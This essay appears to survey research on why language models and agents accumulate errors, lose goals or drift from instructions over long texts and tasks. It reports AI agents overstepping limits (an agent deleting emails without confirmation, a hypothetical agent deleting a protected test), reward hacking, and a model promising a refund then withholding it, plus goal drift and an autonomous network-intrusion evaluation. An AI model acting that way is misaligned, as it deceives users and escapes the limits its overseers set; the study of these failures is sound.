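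These rates are invented. To judge LeCun's argument, we need to know whether real models make more errors as a text grows and whether they recover from them.

### Learning from human text, writing from its own

A language model may make more errors as a text grows, because it learned from human text but has to continue its own, which may include kinds of mistakes that the training text rarely contained. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

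The same problem arises in imitation learning, in which a system learns a task from recordings of an expert. Recordings of a good driver contain few examples of a car halfway off the road. If a car trained on them drifts a little, it reaches a position with fewer training examples, steers worse there, and drifts further. Next-token training is a form of behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning.

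The traditional analysis of behaviour cloning is pessimistic. Suppose the learner errs at 0.1% of steps, and each error ruins every step after it. In a task of 100 steps, about 10% of attempts contain an error, and the error ruins half the steps on average, so the expected loss is about 5 steps. Doubling the length to 200 steps quadruples the expected loss, to about 20 steps.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the loss need not grow like this. Language models learn by maximising the sum of the logarithms of their next-token probabilities. By the chain rule, this sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole text, so the training also fits the model to whole texts. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues derive this bound:

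J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n

J is the average score, R is the highest possible total score, |Π| is the number of models that training can choose from, and n is the number of complete examples. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With a million possible models, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the learner scores at most 1.5% of R below the expert, whether each example has 100 steps or 10,000.

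A constant error rate would still be harmful, but under the conditions of the theorem, the error rate per step falls as the examples get longer, because a longer example contains more steps to learn from. The theorem requires that one of the available models match the expert exactly, that the model use the same weights at every step, as language models do, and that R not increase with length. If the expert chooses at random, the loss shrinks more slowly as examples are added, but it still doesn't have to grow with length.

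In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the Foster team found that the loss did not increase significantly as the tasks got longer. But it increased when small language models had to close a series of brackets in the right order, for example by following "([{" with "}])". Longer series seemed to need a more complex network, which made it harder to meet the condition that some available model match the expert.

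That condition is unrealistic for ordinary text, because no model can represent everything people write exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens without it. Suppose the best available model is at a distance of at most ε² from the true distribution of whole texts. For some problems, next-token training selects a model whose distance is at least proportional to:

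min(1, ε²H)

where H is the length of the text. So even if a good model is available, training may select one that gets worse as texts get longer. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no training method that adds up a separate error for each token can avoid this growth in the worst case. A method that compares whole texts can avoid it, but takes too much computation to be practical.

The two results show that next-token training can cause errors to grow with length but doesn't have to. The second result concerns worst cases, which may not resemble human writing, so only measurements of real models can show whether their errors grow.

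### Growing uncertainty

One way to look for accumulated errors is to compare a model's uncertainty about its own text with its uncertainty about human text. Both can be measured as the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. This average is called entropy for text the model generates and log loss for text people wrote. The two would be equal if the model's texts resembled human ones in this respect.

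In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that GPT-2 was as uncertain on human text as if it were choosing among 23.7 equally likely words. This number rose to 61.2 in long texts that the model generated itself.

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared models' log loss on human text with their entropy on text they generated themselves. They tested 19 models with 0.4 to 72 billion weights, mostly without assistant training, by having them continue Wikipedia articles, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Log loss stayed about the same or fell slightly from one token to the next, while entropy kept rising.

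Larger models had almost the same problem with prose. On average, a model with ten times as many weights had a gap about 11% smaller for articles and stories, but about 50% smaller for code. The gap was roughly proportional to the number of weights raised to the power of −0.05 for articles and stories, and −0.3 for code.

However, entropy measures unpredictability, not mistakes. Earlier studies found that text with too much entropy tends to be incoherent and text with too little tends to be repetitive, but a story can become less predictable without abandoning its plot. The results also describe sampling at temperature 1 without truncation, which is not how people normally use such models.

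### How one rare token could derail a text

Cao and colleagues use a deliberately simple model to explain why size helps so little with prose. The model counts the tokens in its training text and then generates tokens in the same proportions. Once it draws a token that appeared only once in training, the context is unfamiliar, and the model picks all later tokens from a much more random distribution. It never recovers, because the rare token stays in the context.

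If 60 of 1,000 training tokens appear only once, the model has a 6% chance of derailing at each step. To see how this risk changes with more training data, suppose that the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/iᵅ. The chance of drawing a token seen only once is then roughly proportional to:

m^(1/α − 1)

where m is the number of training tokens. For α = 1.5, ten times as much data cuts the risk by about 54%. For α close to 1, it hardly changes the risk, because the extra data introduces new rare words about as quickly as it makes the old ones familiar.

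Cao and colleagues measured α in their three datasets and compared the predicted exponents with those they found in older models (Llama 2 and Pythia) and newer ones (Llama 3 and Qwen2.5).

| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Programs | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

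The prediction gets the difference between prose and code right, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are few. They also didn't test whether entropy jumps after a rare token. In the resampling experiments on GPT-3.5, some of the tokens that changed an answer were spaces or punctuation, so rare words can't be the only cause. The simple model also assumes that recovery is impossible, but a real network can still use the rest of the page to work out what Mara wants if her cell is called an "oubliette".

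### What stability costs

Assistants can write long, coherent texts partly because instruction tuning lowers their entropy. In the largest Qwen2.5 models, entropy fell below log loss. This fits G. and Lindsey's finding that an assistant is almost certain of each next token when it reads its own replies.

But instruction tuning also made the models worse at predicting human text. The Cao team interprets this as a loss of diversity, because a model predicts human text well only if it gives some probability to everything people might write. Lowering the temperature had the same drawback. A tuned model may therefore keep Mara's escape on course partly by avoiding many of the stories a person might have told.

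Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off is avoidable in principle. Their method makes a token less likely if it would leave the rest of the text too uncertain, but it needs a separate predictor of future entropy for every position and every candidate token. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, developed a practical version that looks a limited number of tokens ahead:

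q′(y) ∝ q(y) · exp(−α H(y))

Here q(y) is the model's probability for token y, H(y) is the expected entropy of the next few tokens after y, and α, which is unrelated to the α above, sets the strength of the correction. To save time, the program calculates H only for tokens that could still be picked. On creative writing, another language model preferred the results to those of the usual truncation rules, and accuracy on school mathematics also improved. Like whole-text temperature, this method takes into account what may follow a token, so it can avoid some mistakes rather than having to correct them later.

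### Which errors matter

Arbuzov and colleagues attack the assumption that all tokens are equally important. They cite a measurement by Fang and colleagues that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. They call these key tokens and give them a separate error rate:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate, and e_non is the error rate for all other tokens. As context accumulates, e_non approaches zero, so how fast accuracy falls depends on how k grows with the length of the text. The table assumes that e_key is 0.001 and e_non is zero.

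| Number of key tokens | Correct after 10,000 tokens | Correct after 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.0045% | practically 0% |
| 9% of them | 40.6% | 0.012% |
| The square root of the length | 90.5% | 72.9% |
| Always 50 | 95.1% | 95.1% |

If key tokens make up a constant share of the text, the decline is slower but still exponential. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the text or stops growing, reasoning that even a book requires a limited number of critical decisions. But the 9% they cite is a share, and elsewhere they predict that this share is stable, which would mean that k grows in proportion to length. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

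They also argue that independent errors can't explain why the most common of several answers is often right. But independent errors would tend to produce different wrong answers, leaving the correct one as the most common. The success of this kind of voting is therefore compatible with LeCun's formula and doesn't show that a single long text can recover from a mistake.

### Whether later tokens can undo an error

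Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, reaches a conclusion closer to LeCun's. If every token has at least a probability ε of making the text unacceptable, the chance of failure over L tokens is at least:

1 − γ(L) · exp(−εL)

The factor γ(L) is at most 1 and falls when earlier errors cause further ones. The proof assumes that adding tokens never brings a text closer to the correct one, so later tokens can't undo an error.

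Mistakes accumulate if the text has to match a reference word for word, because a wrong word stays wrong whatever comes after it. For many of the other things people want from a text, later words can correct an earlier mistake. Majumdar suggests that for code, the distance from a correct answer could be the number of failed tests. But in Python, a second definition of a function replaces the first. A model that has written a faulty function can write a correct one below it, and the program will pass tests it would otherwise have failed. Similarly, a model that writes a wrong answer in its reasoning can correct it before it replies.

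For ordinary language, Majumdar counts only errors that commit the model to a wrong meaning and leave it unable to return to the intended one. These errors are permanent by definition, so they are derailments in the sense used here. But the paper gives no evidence for its assumption that their probability never falls below ε. If a page of text about Mara's escape makes derailment less and less likely, the exponential bound doesn't apply.

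Majumdar also shows that a checker can slow the decline by finding deviations and replacing the faulty text. This works best when the checker can recognise an error from the text so far. A compiler can report a missing bracket immediately, but nobody can tell from the first half of a detective story whether the clues will fit the solution.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The assumption that errors are independent is easier to test. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the prompt lists five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong.

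All but the smallest models were almost perfect in the first turn. But when they answered without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on.

To find out why, the Sinha team replaced the earlier totals with ones that contained a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier totals were correct, larger models did better, and those with over 200 billion weights were almost perfect. When more of the earlier totals were wrong, the models made more new errors, and this happened in larger models too. The team calls this self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text plausibly may continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake, just as it would write wrong answers for a character who is bad at sums.

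*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* describes this kind of feedback with a simple equation, which the 2026 paper offers as an intuition and doesn't fit to data:

qₜ ≈ q̄ + c · (q₁ + … + qₜ₋₁)

The probability of an error at step t is qₜ = q̄(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q̄ is the probability when all earlier steps are correct and c is the amount that each earlier error adds to it. If q̄ is 0.1% and each error adds one percentage point, the error rate is 0.27% at step 100, 2% at step 300 and 14% at step 500. LeCun's formula keeps the error rate constant, so it would be too optimistic for such a model.

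*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found a similar pattern in long answers, where models were more accurate early on than later. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right. Difficult questions could explain this by causing errors throughout an answer, so the researchers edited the models' earlier items to see whether later accuracy changed. Adding errors lowered it more than correcting errors raised it.

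How far errors spread also depends on what the model has to keep track of. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used Qwen3 models of the same sizes as Sinha and colleagues, but had them write a counter that goes up by one at each step. The counter stayed accurate where the running total had failed, probably because the total also requires a lookup and a two-digit addition. Inserting other blocks of text into the context disrupted the counter much more than the processing within each step. A model may therefore still be able to carry out a step of a plan after losing track of which step it is on.

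A false statement can also persist because the model keeps copying it. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to predict how a text-based game would change after a series of actions. When the model rewrote its description of the game after each action and used it as the next input, a false statement that the researchers had planted persisted. When the model instead listed all the changes in one pass and a program applied them to the original description, the statement's effect faded.

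### Avoiding a mistake or correcting it

Written reasoning removed self-conditioning in the running-total task. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the history was wrong as when every one was right. But their reasoning didn't refer to the earlier answers, so they seem to have ignored the mistakes rather than corrected them. Deleting the history also helped models that answered without reasoning first, but asking them to check their work didn't fully solve the problem.

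Reasoning also let models take many more steps within a single turn. Even large models couldn't reliably add more than six numbers without it, but with it GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. By LeCun's formula, 80% accuracy means an error about once in 27 steps over six steps, and about once in 10,000 over 2,176 steps. The second rate includes only errors that remain after any corrections in the reasoning.

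Models can learn to correct themselves if they train on their own attempts. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own solutions and training rewards those that end correctly, including some in which it made a mistake and recovered. This reduces exposure bias, because the model practises continuing from its own mistakes. Foster and colleagues construct an example in which learning to recover from a mistake is far easier than learning to avoid it, because the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but the right response to a bad first action is simple. The model that at first miscounted the binary digits of 66666 recovered in this way.

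Training a model on long solutions doesn't automatically teach it to correct its mistakes. In *Through the Valley* (2025), Luo, Li and colleagues trained small models on solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. After 8,000 examples, about 75% of the Qwen models' answers contained reflection, such as reconsidering a step, up from under 5%. But on simple arithmetic, the answers of a model with 7 billion weights grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens while its accuracy fell by 30%. A smaller model wrote "wait" and restated its equations, then made similar mistakes. With more examples, accuracy recovered and answers became shorter, although two of the smallest models never regained their original scores. Luo and colleagues attribute the initial drop to errors accumulating over longer answers. But the training changed the quality of the reasoning as well as its length, so the experiment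 doesn't separate the two causes.

A model may also recognise a mistake and still be misled by it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem and told them to check each one and write a new solution. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 21 problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, with 16 attempts at each.

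| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 41.4% |

The strongest models lost little or no accuracy, while GPT-OSS-20B lost more than half. Labelling the solution as wrong didn't remove the effect. In a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, the models' new expressions were closer in structure to the wrong solution than expressions written from scratch were. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy fell, but voting among independent attempts improved it.

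These results are compatible with those of Sinha and colleagues. In the running-total task, a reasoning model could calculate the answer without reading its earlier mistakes, whereas Cheng and colleagues asked models to read a wrong solution to the problem they had to solve. When the Nemotron models correctly judged the solution to be wrong, they did about as well as without it, or better. GPT-OSS-20B did much worse even when it recognised the error. This comparison favours the models because it includes only the attempts in which they found the error.

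*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that models don't reliably improve their reasoning without outside feedback. It also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer errors, but that these errors lie deeper in the structure of an argument and are harder for the models to find. In that case, both e and r would fall as models improve. If e fell from 0.001 to 0.0001 and r from 5% to 0.5%, 98% of texts in the two-state model would still be on track, but each lapse would last 200 tokens instead of 20.

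Some remedies keep mistakes out of the context instead of relying on the model to overcome them. *LEAD* (2026) found that dividing a long task into isolated steps mattered more for stability than shortening the context. Cheng and colleagues trained models to start over after judging an earlier solution wrong, which restored part of the lost accuracy. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that training can restore a model's normal ability when others' mistakes are in the context, but doesn't always help the model correct its own over several turns.

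Starting again works for a mathematics problem because the question is still in the text. Mara's story may have nothing equivalent to go back to. If the text never showed that she meant to leave by the window, sending her into the cellar doesn't contradict anything written so far, so the model can't recognize it as a mistake.

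## Holding a goal over thousands of steps

An agent usually starts from a text that states its goal, whereas Mara's story may never mention what she intends. An agent here is a language model that works through a program called a harness, which runs the commands the model writes, adds the results to the context and has the model write again. A long task may take thousands of these steps, each with its own random draws, so the agent has many chances to lose the goal and to return to it.

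*The Horizon Gap* distinguishes between the number of steps a task requires, the number of tokens a model can read at once, and memory, meaning whether information remains available in later steps or sessions. A harness can take a model with a short context through a long task by summarising as it goes. A model with a very long context can still start each session without any information from the last one. Keeping to a plan depends on the text the model can read just before it acts.

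### Plans on the page

An agent's instructions state its goal and any restrictions. Its written reasoning records why it chose an action, and its task list records what remains to be done. Notes saved in a file can still be used after the context ends if the harness loads them again. Every forward pass can attend to any of this text that is in the context, so the network can work out the next action from a stated goal instead of inferring the goal.

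Yao and colleagues tested what written reasoning adds in *ReAct* (2022). A language model played a text-based game of household tasks, such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it somewhere else. The prompt contained worked examples, either with actions alone or with occasional written thoughts between the actions. With thoughts, the agent completed 71% of the tasks under the best of six prompts and 48% under the worst. Without them, it completed 45% at best, and it often failed to divide the goal into smaller ones or lost track of where things were.

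Both versions used the same weights, so the improvement wasn't due to basic skill. But writing a thought also gives the network more forward passes before it acts, so the improvement may not come entirely from having the goal in the text.

### A repair that goes wrong

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix an online shop in which refunds of £1,000 or more fail, and tells it not to change the tests. The agent runs the tests, finds a setting that caps refunds at £999, and raises the cap. The refund test still fails, with an error showing that the program can't convert "1,000.00" into a number. The agent reads the code more closely, finds that the cap applies only to gift cards, and rewrites its plan.

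| | Before the failed test | After the failed test |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make large refunds work without changing the tests | The same |
| Supposed cause | The cap on refunds | The comma in the amount |
| Next step | Raise the cap | Restore the cap, then remove the comma before converting |
| Last step | Run all the tests | The same |

The model revises the plan through the same next-token prediction that it uses for all other text. After the error message, the context contains the instruction, the old task list, the code and the evidence that the old idea was wrong. A continuation about the comma is now much more likely than another attempt to raise the cap. Any tendency to raise the cap again has to come from the text, and only the old list still favors it.

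Choosing each action afresh lets an agent retry steps that fail. If each step of a ten-step plan works 90% of the time, a program that carries out the steps without checking the results completes the plan in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of attempts. An agent that notices each failure and can retry once, with the same chance of success, completes each step 99% of the time and the whole plan 90% of the time. In the recovery model, this corresponds to a higher chance of getting back on track. Retrying only helps if the agent can see the failure and undo its effects. A failed test meets both conditions, but an agent that has emailed the wrong customer can't take the message back.

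A new plan can also repeat the mistake behind the old one. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes replanning, which uses the agent's existing picture of its environment, from revising that picture after its predictions keep failing. If the agent still treated the cap as the cause, it might look for a second cap in another file. A note that the cap affects only gift cards would prevent this, as long as it stays in the context.

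### Lost reasons and lost instructions

Contexts fill up and long ones are expensive to process, so harnesses often delete old reasoning or replace earlier text with a summary. In the example, the agent might decide in its reasoning to restore the cap once the refund test passes. If the harness then deletes that reasoning, the raised cap stays in the code with no explanation. The agent has lost its decision, just as the models playing hangman lost their secret word.

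MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, measured this loss in 2025 for its model M2, which alternates between reasoning and acting. On a test of customer-service conversations, M2 scored 87 when the harness kept its earlier reasoning and 64 when the harness deleted it. The scores were 44.0 and 31.4 on a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and 69.4 and 67.2 on software repairs. Repair scores probably fell least because the edited files and test results record much of what the agent has done, whereas a web search leaves little record of why a lead failed. The model had the same weights, and therefore the same skill, in both conditions. But M2 had learned to work with its earlier reasoning available, so deleting it also put the model in an unfamiliar situation.

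Summarizing earlier text can do more harm than deleting it, because a summary looks complete. Suppose the harness summarizes the refund task as "the refund test still fails; make it pass". The agent could then delete the test and still be working consistently towards the goal in the summary, though not the one the user set.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described how an OpenClaw agent began deleting emails without permission. Yue had told it to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for confirmation before acting. The inbox was large enough to trigger a summary of the context, and by Yue's account the summary omitted the instruction to wait. The agent still had the goal of tidying the inbox but had lost the restriction on how to do it. Restrictions are easy to leave out of a summary because they don't describe any work to be done. This is one user's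 diagnosis of one incident, but a simple remedy, in principle, is for the harness to copy the user's instructions word for word and summarise only the rest.

### How long a task agents can finish

The best-known measure of long tasks is the time horizon. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve to an agent's success rate:

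P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵝ)

Here t is the time people need for a task, β sets how steeply the agent's success rate falls as t grows, and H is the horizon, the value of t at which the agent succeeds half the time. In March 2025, the leading model's horizon was about an hour.

METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of the tasks that models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. The same models still fall short of people on open-ended work that requires judgement.

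METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a one-week horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long an agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR excludes work that people could easily divide up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The horizon is therefore a reasonable test of whether an agent can keep to a plan, although it also tests knowledge and skill.

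The exact figures are uncertain. METR had warned that its previous set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, and the new set includes much longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed how METR estimates the time tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a horizon of 40 hours into 17 or 92.

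### Whether the risk of failure is constant

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's results in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* If an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time, its success decays like a radioactive substance:

P(t) = 2^(−t/H)

This is LeCun's formula with minutes instead of tokens. It predicts that an agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 39 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks that take under two minutes. The table compares the formula with METR's curve for β = 1, a value chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

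| Human time for the task | Constant risk | METR's type of curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 84% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 11% |

The two curves nearly match for short tasks, so only tasks well beyond the horizon can distinguish them. Ord found that a constant risk fitted the agents' results fairly well but that people's success fell more slowly on long tasks, perhaps because they were better at correcting earlier mistakes.

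A later analysis makes a constant risk per minute less plausible. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming how a task's difficulty depends on the time a human needs for it. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. With a constant risk of 1% per minute, success would fall from 98% at 2 minutes to 74% at 30. Fithian points out that moving a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

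It also matters whether an agent fails by chance or because it can't do a particular task. METR reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, only about one task in 32 would have had the same result all six times. Most of the variation therefore came from differences between tasks, which points to missing skills more than to bad luck. Some of the consistent successes may still have involved luck, since an agent with a 90% chance of success passes all six runs about half the time.

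Differences between tasks can also make the risk of failure seem to fall over time. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 5% risk of failure per hour and the other half a 50% risk. In the first hour, 27.5% of all attempts fail. After eight hours, nearly all the remaining attempts are on the safer tasks, so only about 5% of them fail in the ninth hour, even though the agent hasn't become any steadier. A falling overall risk therefore doesn't prove that a longer record helps an agent keep to its plan.

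Success rates are even weaker evidence of whether an agent lost its goal. METR checks for one form of goal loss, reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task as intended. People review suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary. Such an agent may carry out its plan skillfully and without error, but the plan is designed to get a high score rather than to do the intended task.

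### A vending machine business

METR's tasks combine difficulty with length. Backlund and Petersson (2025) tried to separate the two in *Vending-Bench*, where each step is easy but the task lasts months of simulated time. The agent has to order stock, set prices and keep a vending machine filled. It starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. A run can use more than 20 million tokens, and the agent has tools for keeping notes.

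Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended its five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. Its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. The model o3-mini averaged $907, and its worst run ended with $369. Every model had runs that went wrong. Some agents misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and some went off on tangents and rarely returned to the task.

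In Claude's worst run, the agent believed an order had arrived before it had. Its attempts to restock the machine failed, and it decided to close the business, which the simulation didn't allow. When the daily fee continued, it treated the charge as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. The other runs show that the model had the skill to sell snacks. A chance variation probably started the trouble, and the model lost the goal afterwards, as each message about a failed business made another such message more likely.

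Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when a run failed and when its context filled up, which is when early messages start to drop out. The collapse in Claude's worst run doesn't look like forgetting either, since the agent kept returning to its mistaken belief. A false belief that stays in the text can evidently do as much damage as losing the goal from it. But five runs per model are too few to show how often each kind of failure happens.

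Andon Labs, the company behind the test, released a harder version in November 2025. *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year, includes dishonest suppliers and scores agents by their final bank balance. When the benchmark was released, Gemini 3 Pro averaged $5,478 and GPT-5.1 averaged $1,473. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. Opus 4.6 multiplied its starting money by 16, so it evidently kept running the business through the year, and its shortfall seems to reflect limited skill more than losing track of the goal.

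Claude Opus 4.6 also promised a customer a refund and then chose not to pay it, to save money. Its instructions told it to do whatever it took to maximise the balance. It kept to that goal over a very long run but failed to show the honesty that most employers would take for granted.

### The same long task, again and again

Averages over a few runs don't show how often a model would finish the same long task over many attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from repeated attempts at one such task in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The task was to compromise a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

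Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours. A model with less than a 78% chance of success per run would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). For GPT-6.2 Astra, a success rate of at least 78% corresponds to at most about one fatal derailment per 62 hours of work. The same calculation gives at most about one per 156 hours for GPT-6 Astra, but it leaves out the runs that didn't finish.

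The models wrote a huge number of tokens in those hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of its median time. Chance greatly affected how long the models took, but not whether they succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol failed consistently, which suggests that it lacked the skill, since a capable but erratic model would probably succeed occasionally.

The test had safeguards switched off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Active defenders would have made it a harder test of whether the models could resume a plan after a disturbance. The models' success also doesn't show that the character in the text had any aim of its own, because AISI assigned the goal. To learn whether a character has aims that nobody assigned, researchers would have to see what it pursues when the instructions leave the choice open or conflict with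 those aims.

### Drifting towards another goal

Giving an agent a second goal tests more directly whether it loses its first. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a simulated share portfolio. The instructions set one goal, such as reducing emissions, and the environment then put pressure on the agent to pursue another, such as profit. In the hardest version, the agent first spent many steps on the competing goal before it had to return to its main one.

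All four models tested drifted from their assigned goal to some extent, though the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to it almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. Drift increased as the models became more likely to continue the pattern of their earlier actions. If an agent has bought profitable shares fifty times, its context contains fifty examples of a character who wants profit and only one instruction to pursue a different goal. Buying a different share is no harder, so the agent has lost the goal rather than the skill to pursue it.

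Newer models resist this pressure better, but partly because the text they continue from records their own good behaviour. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of simulation and found recent models largely robust. But when those models were given a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, many continued in the same direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Results also varied with the wording of the prompt.

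The effect resembles self-conditioning, in which a record of errors leads to further errors, except that here the record shows the pursuit of a different goal. It also suggests that drift can cause more drift. A model that rarely takes the first wrong step keeps a history free of drift and remains stable, but it may be much less stable after an unlucky sample, a faulty summary or a handover from a weaker agent.

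### Drifting out of character

A character can also change without giving up a task. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024) gave two chatbots instructions about how to behave, let them talk to each other, and tested during the conversation whether each still followed its instructions. Both LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds.

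Li and colleagues attribute this partly to attention, which shifted away from the instructions as the conversation grew. The softmax formula shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 instruction tokens with a score of 2 each, and every conversation token has a score of 0. With 900 tokens of conversation, the instructions receive 45% of the attention. With 9,900 tokens, they receive 7%. A network can learn to offset this decline by scoring instructions more highly. With a score of 5 each, the instruction tokens would still receive 60% of the attention in the longer conversation.

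These characters existed only because of a prompt. The assistant character is also trained into the weights, but it can drift too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, recorded the activations of three open models as they played 275 characters. The activations varied most along a direction that ran from roles close to the default assistant, such as a consultant, to distant ones, such as a ghost. In long simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant's end when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but moved away from it when the user was emotionally vulnerable or asked them to reflect on their own nature.

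The subject of the conversation therefore mattered more than its length. When the researchers limited how far the activations could move along this direction, harmful replies to prompts that tried to change the character fell by roughly half, and the models' general abilities hardly changed. This is evidence that the direction affects behaviour rather than just correlating with it.

The experiments by G. and Lindsey and by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues also suggest that training makes the assistant steadier than a character set up by a prompt. But these studies used different models and measures, so they can't be combined to estimate how many more steps a trained character will last. Keeping a character is also separate from keeping a goal. The agent repairing the shop could stay polite and careful after a summary removed the instruction about the tests, and Mara could lose her accent and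 still be heading for the window.

### Inconsistent and systematic failures

When an agent fails a long task, it may be pursuing the wrong goal or no goal in particular. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) tries to separate these cases by repeating a task and dividing the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The paper defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. A model with high bias fails in the same way each time, as a system with the wrong goal would, while one with high variance fails differently each time, which the paper compares to industrial accidents.

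In a multiple-choice question, we can represent each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and apply the formula to every option. The table shows three invented models on a question where the correct answer is A.

| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 20%, B 80% | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.60 | 20% |
| A, B, C, D and E 20% each | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 50% |
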